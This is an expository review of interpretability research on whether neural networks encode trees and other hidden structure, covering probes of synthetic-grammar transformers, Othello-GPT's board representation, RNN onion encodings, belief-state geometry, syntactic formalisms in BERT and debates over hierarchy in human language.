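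They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next digit, then used a linear probe to predict which symbol stood above each digit at every level of the tree. The probe could combine hidden states from the whole string, with weights that depended only on position. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent for the hardest grammar.

| Level of the tree | Standard GPT-2 | GPT-2 with constant attention | Untrained GPT-2 |
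|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the digits | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Two above | 97.6 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| Three above | 94.3 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| Four above | 88.4 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 85.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

Training made a difference of about 50 percentage points in the middle of the tree but only 17 near the root for the standard network. Symbols near the root cover long stretches of a string, so position alone probably predicts many of them.

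Allen-Zhu and Li also limited the probe to the hidden state at the end of a phrase, or to that state and its immediate neighbours. This was enough to identify the symbols whose phrases ended there. The probe could no longer assemble the answer from the whole string, so the network must have computed most of the answer itself. Their claim that the hidden states encode the tree was right for these grammars. However, they chose grammars with neatly separated levels to get clear results, and most natural languages are less tidy.

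Allen-Zhu and Li also suggest that the network does something like dynamic programming. A dynamic-programming parser records which stretches of a string can form which symbols, then combines neighbouring stretches. If digits 1 to 3 can form b, digits 4 to 6 can form c, and the grammar has the rule a → b c, it records that digits 1 to 6 can form a. To do this at digit 6, the parser must look up what it stored at digit 3. In the trained networks, the ends of phrases attended strongly to the ends of neighbouring earlier phrases, even after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance.

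The network with constant attention makes this explanation less convincing. It averages over fixed windows of earlier positions, whatever digits they contain, so it can't pick out the ends of phrases. Yet it matched the grammar's probabilities more closely than the standard network did, and the probe recovered the tree from it at least as well. Versions with better attention matched the probabilities more closely still, so selective attention seems to help, but it isn't necessary for encoding the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that dynamic programming can be carried out in exponentially many ways, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against their claim. The claim goes further than their evidence, but they could have tested it by changing the stored symbol at the end of one phrase and checking whether the network then built a different larger phrase.

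### A board that the network never saw

The structure behind a sequence can be something other than a tree, such as the position on a game board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs change colour. A transcript of the game lists only the squares played, so working out the colours requires tracking which discs change with each move.

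Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised the games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02%.

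Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% or more when the same kind of probe was applied to an untrained network. When the researchers altered the hidden states until the probe classified one square differently, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. They concluded that the network had a non-linear representation of the board.

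Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the non-linearity came from the labels. A linear probe trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas one trained to classify discs as black or white reached only about 75%.

A little algebra explains the gap. Let s be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

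c = s × m

A linear probe can add s and m with any weights, but it can't multiply them, so it would fail to find the colour even if the network represented both perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer could do the multiplication itself. Li and colleagues were right that the network tracked the board but wrong about the format. A researcher who trusted only their linear probes would have concluded that the network represented less structure than it did.

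The new labels also gave a simpler way to change the board. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the hidden states to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 2.72 errors on average without the added vector and 0.10 with it, about as low as the 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

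*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) asks how much of the board a probe could get right without information about any flipped discs. The paper calculates this floor from where the discs were placed, then measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe recovers:

(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for black and white discs scored 74.5%, which is −0.30 as a share of the available improvement and implies that ignoring flips would score about 80%. The probe therefore did worse than ignoring flips altogether, though its score looked like partial success. The linear probe for the player's own discs scored 98.6% and recovered 92% of the available improvement, so this evidence shows that the network works out the flips.

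Other researchers have extended the finding to more networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven families of models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) finds that the linear probe also works on a transformer with one layer. Such a network can't replay the game one move at a time as a person would. Even the original eight-layer network has too few layers to do so for a 60-move game, so it reaches nearly the same board by a different procedure.

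Researchers are less sure how the network gets from the board to a legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule might be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts rather than follow the same two steps for every move.

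*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and concludes that the network has a "systematic understanding" of Othello, as the paper defines the term. The probes and interventions are strong evidence that the network tracks the board and uses that information. They are weaker evidence that it understands the game in the everyday sense, since it only had to find legal moves, not good ones.

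### Symbols stored at different sizes

Finding the right labels made the Othello board linear, but some networks store information in a way that no such relabelling would make linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. Everything a network retained after the last symbol had to fit in its hidden state. The networks' hidden states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers. All of the networks did well, and the smallest reached 95% accuracy.

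The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, a separate set of directions in the hidden state. They used distributed alignment search to look for these subspaces and swapped their contents between sequences. They then tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Both attempts failed on the smallest networks, but the search worked on small networks that copied symbols without receiving their own previous output.

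The researchers then noticed that the small networks let in less of each new symbol as the sequence went on. This suggested that a symbol's position determined the size of its contribution to the state. Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The digits 3, 1 and 2 can share the single number

3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 3.12

To change the middle digit from 1 to 4, we add 0.1 × (4 − 1), which gives 3.42. But to read the middle digit, we must first remove the 3, and a linear function can't do that. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because reading an inner layer requires peeling off the outer ones. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, they changed the state h to

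h′ = h + g(j) × (e_B − e_A)

Here e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the two symbols, and g(j) is a learned scale for the position. The next table shows how often each kind of change produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
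| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first row is a somewhat harder test than the second, because the researchers swapped about half of the symbols at once, while for pairs they changed one symbol at a time. This difference in difficulty can't explain the results for the smallest networks, where both linear methods failed almost completely.

The researchers' original hypothesis was right for the two largest networks and wrong for the smallest. If they had stopped after the linear tests, they might have wrongly concluded that the small networks did not store the symbols separately. The onion method is non-linear, but its fixed formula gives it much less freedom than the maps that can align almost any algorithm with any network. In the largest networks, both the onion and linear methods worked, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the format it uses is the only correct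 description.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

In the repeat task, the network reads every symbol it has to store. Other sequences come from processes with hidden states that the network never sees. Suppose a process repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each position in the cycle. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

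After each new token x, the belief in each hidden state j changes according to Bayes' rule:

new belief in j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(x, j | i)

Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j. The next table applies this rule to the repeating process.

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
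|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A network that tracks belief states would therefore represent them differently, while one that represents only its next-token prediction would represent them identically.

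Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from known processes and looked for this difference. One process has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. The researchers calculated this shape from the theory of optimal prediction, then fitted a linear map from the network's final activations, each a vector of 64 numbers, to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on only 20% of the data. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the inputs, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, which showed that the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

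The fractal doesn't show whether the network represents more than its next-token predictions. In this process, differences between belief states closely match differences between next-token predictions, so a network that represented only the predictions could produce much the same fractal.

A second process is a better test because many of its 36 belief states predict the same next token. It produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. The researchers measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. In this case, therefore, the network kept more information than its next-token prediction contains.

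The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find the belief states for the second process. The last layer did not represent them fully, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next prediction. The regressions don't show whether the network uses the belief states. They also provide no evidence that the network represents a tree, because each process has only a few hidden states and no nesting.

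### Good predictions from a wrong map

Researchers can also test from a network's output whether it has learned the states behind a sequence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues based two such tests on a classic result about state machines. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. With brackets, for example, `{` and `(){` both leave only `{` open, so the same strings can follow either. If two sequences lead to different states, the network should allow some continuation after one sequence but not after the other.

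These tests are much harder to pass than a check that the next token is legal, because many states allow the same next token. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns, and probes could usually recover the taxi's current location. But the networks trained on efficient routes did badly on both tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained streets that do not exist. Forced detours also made the networks fail more often. Legal turns and successful probes were therefore not enough to show that the networks had an accurate map.

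The same tests gave a more favourable result for the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, but not for the version trained on championship games, which did much worse. Li and colleagues had originally found a similar gap. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The best non-linear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares for that version, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games. The championship data had far fewer games, and strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network trained on them has less chance to learn the full rules.

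Failing these tests doesn't prove that a network lacks the right states. It might track the taxi's location correctly and still give slightly different probabilities to the same continuation after two routes. The researchers also have to choose how low a probability counts as forbidding a turn. But a network that treats the same junction differently depending on how the taxi got there is at least not using a single reliable map.

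*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searches adversarially for legal sequences of moves in a board game that lead a model to predict an illegal one. In these failures, the board position that a probe decoded tended to agree with the true position better than the model's prediction did. Training the model and the probe together barely reduced the number of illegal moves, although the researchers had expected it to improve the model's representation of the board. They conclude that the position the probe decodes has only a weak causal link to the model's moves.

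This seems to conflict with the Othello interventions, in which changing the network's representation of the board changed its moves. The results may differ because the 2026 probe reads the same final state that produces the prediction. By then the network may already have chosen its move, and the board representation may just be left over from earlier layers. Changing the representation in those earlier layers during the failed games would show whether the network had stopped using it or had used it and then made a mistake in choosing the move.

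## How can one choose between a tree and a rival description?

Researchers could compare a probe's output with the real board in Othello. They have no such reference for the sentence "The dogs near the cat bark", because linguists disagree about its tree and some psychologists doubt that speakers need one. Researchers therefore have to decide which kind of tree best describes a network's hidden states, and whether any tree describes them better than something simpler.

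### One set of states, several grammars

A constituency tree and a dependency tree for the same sentence contain much of the same information. We can convert the constituency tree into a dependency tree by choosing a head word for each phrase and linking the heads of the phrase's other parts to that word. Different choices of head, such as "cat" or "near" for "near the cat", give different dependency trees.

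In the other direction, each word forms a phrase with everything below it in the dependency tree. This gives "near the cat", "the dogs near the cat" and the whole sentence, but misses "the dogs" and "the cat", because the tree attaches "near" and "the" directly to "cat" without showing which of them joins it first. A rule that attaches articles before anything else recovers both phrases. *Constituency Structure over Eojeol in Korean Treebanks* (2025) describes conversion in both directions for Korean when the two trees use the same basic units.

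If a network's states encode one of these trees and the words' parts of speech, a sufficiently flexible probe can therefore recover the other trees too. Its success with one formalism is not evidence against the other formalisms. The formalisms still differ, since each conversion needs extra rules. *A Fundamental Algorithm for Dependency Parsing (With Corrections)* (2025) calls it a misconception that every dependency parser is a constituency parser in another notation.

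The structural probe can't compare the two kinds of tree directly because it measures distances between words, and a phrase such as "near the cat" has no hidden state of its own. *Derivational Probing* lists this as a limitation of its results, which may not carry over to constituency grammar.

### Which dependency tree fits better?

Researchers can, however, use the structural probe to compare two dependency schemes. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared Universal Dependencies with a surface-syntactic version, which makes "near" the head of "near the cat" and an auxiliary such as "has" the head of its clause. The researchers trained probes on multilingual BERT and on ELMo in 13 languages and measured the share of words whose head each probe identified correctly.

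Universal Dependencies did better by three percentage points in BERT's seventh layer and by four in a weighted average of all its layers. In Italian and Japanese, the gap was more than ten points in some layers. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions.

Much of this gap may come from the shape of the trees. In the dogs sentence, the second "the" is three edges below "bark" in Universal Dependencies and four edges below it in the surface-syntactic tree. Across the 13 languages, the longest path from the top of a tree to the bottom averaged 4.2 edges in Universal Dependencies and 5.9 in the surface-syntactic scheme. The gap in favour of Universal Dependencies tended to be larger for languages whose trees gained more height in the surface-syntactic scheme, with a correlation of 0.82.

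Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on BERT, adjusting BERT's parameters during training. These parsers found 89.9% of heads in one scheme and 89.6% in the other, not a significant difference. BERT therefore seems to provide a good basis for either tree, although a single linear map reproduces the distances in shallow trees more easily.

Prepositions give some evidence of a more genuine preference. The phrase "near the cat" could belong with "dogs" or with the verb. Universal Dependencies shows which by what "cat" attaches to, and the surface-syntactic scheme by what "near" attaches to. As expected, the probe attached prepositions more accurately under Universal Dependencies. But it was not correspondingly less accurate on nouns, although their attachments were harder to decide under that scheme. This suggests that direct links between content words fit BERT's states somewhat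 better, at least for a linear probe.

### A distinction that dependency distance cannot show

A network might also represent grammatical distinctions that Universal Dependencies leaves out. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (May 2026), Chen and Chin looked for one from the minimalist programme, Noam Chomsky's more recent approach to syntax. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in units called phases, and once a phase is complete, most of its contents are closed to further operations. A question word such as "what" starts next to the verb it belongs with and crosses phase boundaries on its way to the front of the sentence.

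The researchers compared three kinds of question. In all three, one edge connects the embedded subject ("him" or "he") to the embedded verb ("eat" or "ate"), so a probe that reproduced dependency distances perfectly would give the same distance between them in each.

| Question | Phase boundaries that "what" crosses | Edges between embedded subject and verb | Probe distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
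| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 1 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | 1 | shorter |

They built 1,000 such sets and tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the probes on ordinary dependency distances in a corpus of web text. In most layers of every model, the distance was longer than the baseline in the "expect" questions and shorter in the "think" questions. The differences were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of about 2 to 3.

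Word order can't explain this pattern. The extra "to" could lengthen the distance in the second question, but the subject and verb are adjacent in both the first and the third. The amount of structure in the clause can't explain the pattern either, if more structure always means more distance. The meaning of the main verb probably isn't the cause, because "What did she expect he ate?" still gave a shorter distance than "What did she expect him to eat?" in all 13 models, though both use "expect".

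Chen and Chin explain the result by proposing that words inside the same completed phase have more similar states. In the "expect" question, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat". In the "think" question, a boundary also separates "he" from "ate", but a larger embedded phase contains both words, and they propose that its effect is stronger. Nothing in phase theory concerns distances between hidden states or determines which effect should be stronger. The theory could have fit a longer distance in the third question almost as easily, so the match is less impressive.

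A simpler explanation is that "he ate" looks like an ordinary subject and verb, while "him eat" doesn't. Chen and Chin tested this with an interchange intervention. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced its hidden state at "expect" with the state at a verb like "think" from another question. The words "him to eat" stayed the same. If their account is right, this replacement should move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" closer together. The opposite replacement should reverse both changes.

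In eight of the 13 models, all four changes went in the predicted direction. In 11, at least one of the two replacements produced both of its predicted changes. Swapping verbs of the same class, such as "think" and "believe", had no consistent effect. In Qwen3-4B, "him" and "eat" moved apart although they were predicted to move closer, and the researchers suggest that this model's distances depend more on surface features.

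The intervention rules out any explanation based only on the words after the main verb. But the state at "think" may just signal to later layers that a full clause with a tensed verb is likely to follow. A label with three values, one for each type of clause, could carry that information without phases. Unlike such a label, the phase account predicts opposite changes in advance, if we accept its extra assumption. Chen and Chin treat phases as one possible explanation and the pattern of distances as their firmer finding.

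The study measured how one internal state affects others, but did not test whether the model's predictions change. It explicitly leaves open whether the model's behaviour relies on this structure. It shows that the states encode more than dependency distances, even though those distances fit them well, but it does not yet show that the network uses the information for its task, as Harding requires.

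### Replacing an encoding with a formula

A probe can succeed while using only a small part of a hidden state. Another approach is to write down a complete description, calculate the states it implies, and measure how far they are from the network's actual states. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to recurrent networks that compress a sequence into one vector.

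They described each sequence as a set of fillers and roles. In 5, 2, 4, the fillers are the digits, and the role of the 2 might be "second from the left". Each filler f and each role r has its own vector. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, so (1, 2) and (3, 5) give 3, 5, 6 and 10. The formula for the whole sequence is

encoding ≈ M(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

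where M is a linear map. The researchers chose a set of roles, then trained the vectors and M to match the network's encodings as closely as possible. For a stricter test, they passed the calculated encoding to the network's decoder, with no further training, and checked whether it reproduced the original sequence. They called the success rate substitution accuracy.

The networks had learned to store and repeat up to six digits. For a network that read left to right, roles based on position from the left gave a substitution accuracy of 0.87, and those based on position from the right gave 0.11. Roles that combined both positions, such as "second of three", gave over 0.99. A network built to follow a tree matched only roles based on position in that tree.

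The description with both positions fits best, but it uses 21 roles for sequences of up to six digits, compared with six for position from the left. Giving the same vector to every role with the same left position makes it equivalent to the simpler scheme, so it should never fit the training data worse. McCoy and colleagues found that merging roles in this way lost little accuracy. Whether the difference justifies 15 extra roles depends on how much accuracy a researcher needs.

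They then studied four networks that encode English sentences. The simplest description was a bag of words, which gives every word the same role and so ignores order. The next table shows the errors for this description and for roles based on a tree, each divided by the error when fitting random vectors.

| Sentence encoder | Bag of words | Position in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 | 0.16 |
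| Skip-thought | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| SPINN | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The last two networks, which are built around trees, gained most from tree roles. For the other two, a bag of words did nearly as well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these encodings are mostly bags of words with some incomplete structural information, although the networks might also use some structure that the researchers did not try.

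A description with a small error can still miss an important difference. "The dogs near the cat" and "The cat near the dogs" are the same bag of words but need different verb forms. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another gave the same answer for SPINN's real encodings and those calculated from tree roles 76% of the time, compared with only 58% for those calculated from a bag of words. Researchers should therefore judge what a description leaves out by its effect on the task as well as by its size. These encoders predate modern language models, so the results are limited evidence about today's networks.

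### Searching for the tree that fits best

McCoy and colleagues had to choose the trees in advance. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) instead searched for the tree that best matches a transformer's computation. If a network builds its representation of a sentence from the bottom up, its vector for a phrase should depend only on the words in that phrase, so "the dogs" should have the same vector whatever comes after it.

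For each string of neighbouring words p in a sentence S, they combined the words' vectors in two ways. In one, the network processed the whole sentence normally. In the other, they blocked attention from p to the words outside it. They then measured the distance between the two results:

SCI(S, p) = d(v(p in S), v(p alone))

Span contextual invariance (SCI) is lower when the surrounding words matter less. The tree projection is the binary tree whose phrases have the lowest total SCI.

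"The dogs bark" has two possible binary trees, one with the phrase "the dogs" and the other with "dogs bark". Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "the dogs" and 0.3 for "dogs bark". The search returns the first tree because its distance is smaller. A network that ignored context would fit every tree perfectly, so the researchers measure how much better the chosen tree fits than the average tree. The average distance here is 0.2, so the tree score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

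They also proved that the error of the best possible tree-structured copy of the network is at most the total SCI of the best trees. A low total therefore shows that some tree-structured network would produce similar phrase vectors, but such a network might exist even when the total is high.

The researchers trained eight transformer encoders on three tasks: turning artificial English sentences into logical formulas, carrying out nested operations on lists, and translating questions about US geography into database-style queries. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training. On the first two tasks, the chosen trees also moved closer to the correct ones. On the list task, the chosen trees were more accurate than those from a probe trained on correct examples.

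To test whether the trees reflected how words influence each other, the researchers altered one word's input and measured how much another word's vector changed. In six of the eight encoders, the vector changed more when the two words were in the same phrase than when they were equally far apart but not in the same phrase. Phrases from random trees showed no such difference. This is good evidence that the trees capture more than the distance between words.

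Murty and colleagues also compared tree scores with accuracy on new combinations of familiar words. On the logical formulas and the geography questions, the tree score predicted this accuracy better than performance on ordinary test examples did. On the list task, ordinary performance already predicted it perfectly. The result supports a rich reading because it links the tree score to accuracy on new combinations, though a correlation can't show that the tree-like computation caused that accuracy.

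The method is not fully neutral between trees, because the researchers allowed normal attention up to a certain point in the network and chose that point by how well the resulting trees matched the correct ones. The method also always returns a tree, even for a network that doesn't build one. If a network grouped "the dogs" and "the cat" but arranged nothing above them, its best tree could still score better than an average tree, because it would include both groups. To distinguish a full tree from a few short groups, researchers would need to compare the two descriptions directly.

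The results also depend on the training task. When the researchers trained encoders to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, only two of five became more tree-like, and none moved towards the correct trees. They attribute this to the small amount of data, so the finding doesn't show what happens in large language models.

### The case for flatter structure

Some psychologists think that even people rely on trees less than linguists suppose. Frank, Bod and Christiansen (2012), in *How hierarchical is language use?*, argue that we should not assume hierarchical structure too quickly, because a sequential account is simpler and makes human language more continuous with other animals' abilities. They add that sequential structure explains a good deal of evidence from brain recordings, behaviour and computer models.

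On the rival account, people store and combine familiar sequences, called constructions. University of Amsterdam's *language use simpler than presumed* (2012) gives the example of "bread and water", which speakers probably store as a unit, unlike "water and bread". A syntax tree treats the two orders alike, so it misses this difference in what speakers know.

More recent work continues this argument. Poletiek, Hagoort and Bocanegra (2025) propose in *Recalling sequences from memory can explain the distribution of recursive structures* that memory for sequences explains where languages use clauses inside clauses. In January 2026, Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen reported evidence that people mentally represent strings of words that do not form a phrase. Their episode of the podcast Because Language, *Are Trees Real?*, discusses "wanna" and "gonna", which join words across the boundaries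 in a tree. Christiansen told SciTechDaily that flatter structure might account for language use in general.

This finding shows that trees alone are not a full explanation, but people could store such strings and also build trees, and other experiments suggest that they do. In *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues (2022) asked people to interpret phrases like "second blue ball" when shown, for example, a row of one red ball followed by two blue ones. On a flat reading, the phrase means the ball that is both second in the row and blue. If "blue ball" is a phrase inside the larger one, the answer is the second of the blue balls, which is third in the row. People followed this hierarchical reading.

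Brennan and Hale (2019), in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, found similar evidence in ordinary listening. They recorded electrical brain activity while people listened to an audiobook. Predictions from a hierarchical model explained part of the response that sequential predictions did not.

Evidence about people bears only indirectly on networks. If speakers mostly combine stored sequences, a network could predict most of their text without trees. Even if speakers use trees, and their text therefore contains patterns that a network would benefit from learning, the network may learn something else. Coopmans and colleagues found that a recurrent network gave the hierarchical reading when all its training examples required it, but strongly favoured the flat reading when the examples fitted both.

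### Two rules for one verb

In verb agreement, for example, one simple rival to the tree rule is that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it, whereas the tree rule is that the verb agrees with the noun that heads its subject.

| Beginning of the sentence | Nearest noun | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs | bark | bark |
| The dogs near the cats | bark | bark |
| Near the cat the dogs | bark | bark |
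| The dogs near the cat | barks | bark |
| The dog near the cats | bark | barks |
| The dogs whose owner feeds the cat | barks | bark |

The two rules give different answers only for the last three beginnings. Qin and colleagues used this kind of contrast to test small transformers on verb agreement. They trained the networks on sentences where both rules gave the same answer, and varied how often a relative clause interrupted the main clause. When only 5% of the sentences had such a clause, most networks scored below chance on new sentences like "The dogs near the cat", so the nearest-noun rule describes many of them better. As the share rose to 50%, most networks came to give the answers that the tree rule predicts.

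A defender of the lean description can repair it after each new failure, but the list of repairs keeps growing, as it does for the bracket machine that needs no stack. The tree rule covers "The dogs whose owner feeds the cat" unchanged, if the grammar can parse it.

We can put a number on this trade-off by adding the length of a rule to the length of its list of exceptions:

total length = L(rule) + L(answers given the rule)

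Suppose the nearest-noun rule takes 20 bits to write down and gives the wrong verb in 5% of sentences, while a grammar that finds subjects takes 200 bits. Recording which sentences are exceptions to the nearest-noun rule then takes about 0.29 bits per sentence.

| Number of sentences | Nearest noun and its exceptions | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 306 bits | 200 bits |

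The nearest-noun rule is the shorter description up to about 630 sentences, and the tree rule is shorter after that. The best argument from simplicity in favour of trees is that the same tree also helps with questions and pronouns, so its length is spread over several tasks, while a list of heuristics needs new entries for each.

The calculation is weak because the lengths of the rules are invented. They depend on the notation, and nobody knows how hard a grammar is for a network to learn or how much capacity it takes to store. Frank and colleagues could also object that they do not propose a list of hand-written repairs. One general ability to learn sequences might acquire thousands of patterns, and the mechanism would then be simple even if the list of what it had learned was long.

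The best description of English also may not be the best description of a network, so researchers have to choose between the rules by comparing them with the network's own answers, including its mistakes. Suppose a network picks the right verb 98% of the time when both nouns have the same number and 90% when they differ. The tree rule predicts 100% in both cases, and the nearest-noun rule predicts 100% and 0%. The tree rule is much closer, but it doesn't explain the drop of eight points unless researchers add a slight preference for the nearest noun. They could then test whether this combined description also predicts the network's errors on subjects with "whose" clauses, which they had not used to choose it.
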